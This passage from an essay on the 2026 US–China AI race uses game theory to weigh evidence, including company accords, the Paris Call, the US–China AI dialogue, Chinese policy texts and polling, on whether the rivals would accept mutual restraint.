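Critics attribute Anthropic's support for limits to self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules in its favour. If he is right, Anthropic's support for limits shows only that it wants its competitors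 to be limited. But OpenAI and xAI also backed the September proposal, and they can't all be protecting first place, though they could all be protecting themselves from smaller companies, for which audits and evaluators would be a heavier burden.

Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that it is racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, which pushes others to race as well. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is good advice in a stag hunt where each side doubts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pause would gain time but give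 China no reason to stop.

### What governments have agreed to

The American government has asked companies to be careful but has not asked them to slow down. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

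Such controls may well make AI safer, but they won't by themselves make anyone want to stop. In the models of the race, a lower risk of catastrophe raises the payoff for building alone. The accord could still help a later agreement to limit speed, because auditors already inside the companies could check compliance.

The government can act quickly to restrain the companies when it wants to. In June, by Parekh's account, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. These measures limited what the companies could sell but did not stop them from building models.

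Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He wants to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Countries with little chance of building superintelligence first give up little by supporting restraint, so their support is almost no evidence of what the United States and China would do.

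The United States and China made a small start of their own in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington and the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Both governments said that the dialogue is about "risks and benefits". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that it had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

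Each government evidently thinks there could be an accident it would want to hear about. That is some evidence that both take loss of control or misuse seriously, but rivals in any of these games would want such a channel. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. The dialogue could matter more if it lets each side learn how worried the other is. The two leaders sound different on this. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

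### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Vance and the American Enterprise Institute both assumed that China would carry on. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, questioned this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that American talk of a race could help to start one. Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress in 2026 supported a similar conclusion.

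Official Chinese texts mostly support them. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on putting AI to use, aiming for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government wrote that AI should always remain under human control. It also objected to countries forming exclusive groups to obstruct others' AI development, a description that fits American chip policy from Beijing's point of view. China would therefore probably not welcome a limit that froze it in second place, even if it welcomed an equal one.

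There are three reasons for caution. First, governments can keep programmes secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons laboratories. Second, Chinese companies may want superintelligence even if their government doesn't. In Wu's roadmap, at least one says it does, though a company head looking for investors has reason to sound ambitious. Third, China is short of advanced chips. Its government may say that it prefers useful applications because it can't yet race to superintelligence, then change its mind when it has more chips. We can therefore infer little from its present behaviour about whether it would prefer building superintelligence alone to mutual restraint.

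If China isn't racing, the American argument for racing out of fear loses its main premise, much as the Cold War version did when satellites showed there was no missile gap. The United States might still race, but it would need to defend the claim that it gains by building even when China doesn't.

Chinese observers don't take American warnings at face value. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared losing. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai examined the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's safety proposals, much as Karpf and Sacks did. This suspicion is understandable, because Amodei calls for coordination with China and for stricter limits on its chips in the same essay, and a reader in Beijing may believe only the call for limits. Smith argues that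 the world needs to make China "properly scared" of AI. Fear of AI itself would help, but warnings from the country that is ahead may only persuade Chinese leaders that it wants to stay ahead.

The race could end badly even if neither side is aggressive. If both would prefer a joint slowdown but each thinks the other is bluffing, they are in what Plous called a perceptual dilemma. But we can't conclude from the public record that they are in one, because it doesn't establish that either government would prefer a joint slowdown.

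### What the public wants

Americans are much keener on slowing AI development than their government is. In February 2026, 63 per cent told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent that it was advancing too slowly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right, and 8 per cent too slowly. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

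People who give these answers would probably prefer restraint by both sides to a race. We can't tell from the answers whether they would want the United States to stop if China carried on, or to carry on if China stopped. Pollsters could ask both questions. They came closer in the 1982 poll on the nuclear freeze, when they asked Americans both what they wanted and whether they expected the Soviet Union to cheat.

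In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The question was about ordinary products, and people in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters. But if Chinese leaders are as optimistic as the public, they may think the risk of catastrophe is too low to make the race a stag hunt, and the two countries would then be playing different games. If the American government held back, it would then need a way to penalise cheating.

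### How close has anyone come to a test?

Two interruptions at AI companies are poor tests of whether rivals would slow down if one company stopped. Altman said that the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and Anthropic lost the use of its best products for twenty days in June. Both interruptions were unplanned, and other companies were still racing, so even a company that would gladly have joined a general slowdown had no reason to slow down.

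Anthropic's present delay is a slightly better test because it is deliberate and public. If OpenAI and Google also delay their large training runs without a law requiring it, that would be real evidence of a stag hunt between the companies. If they don't, we learn less, because each still has to worry about the other and about China.

Several companies have asked for limits that would also bind themselves. This is evidence against deadlock over the pace of development, though it would be stronger if they had given up more. The two governments have so far agreed only to talk and to report incidents. A government would reveal more about its preferences by offering to cap its largest training runs if the other side did the same and let inspectors check. Reagan made a conditional offer of this kind in 1981 on missiles in Europe.

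Even a sincere offer to limit weapons wouldn't show that a government was in a stag hunt, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma also wants a binding limit. Its behaviour under the limit would be more informative, particularly if it complied where inspectors couldn't see. For the hydrogen bomb, the best evidence of which situation the American government was in came from the secret advice Truman's advisers wrote to him, which historians couldn't read for decades.
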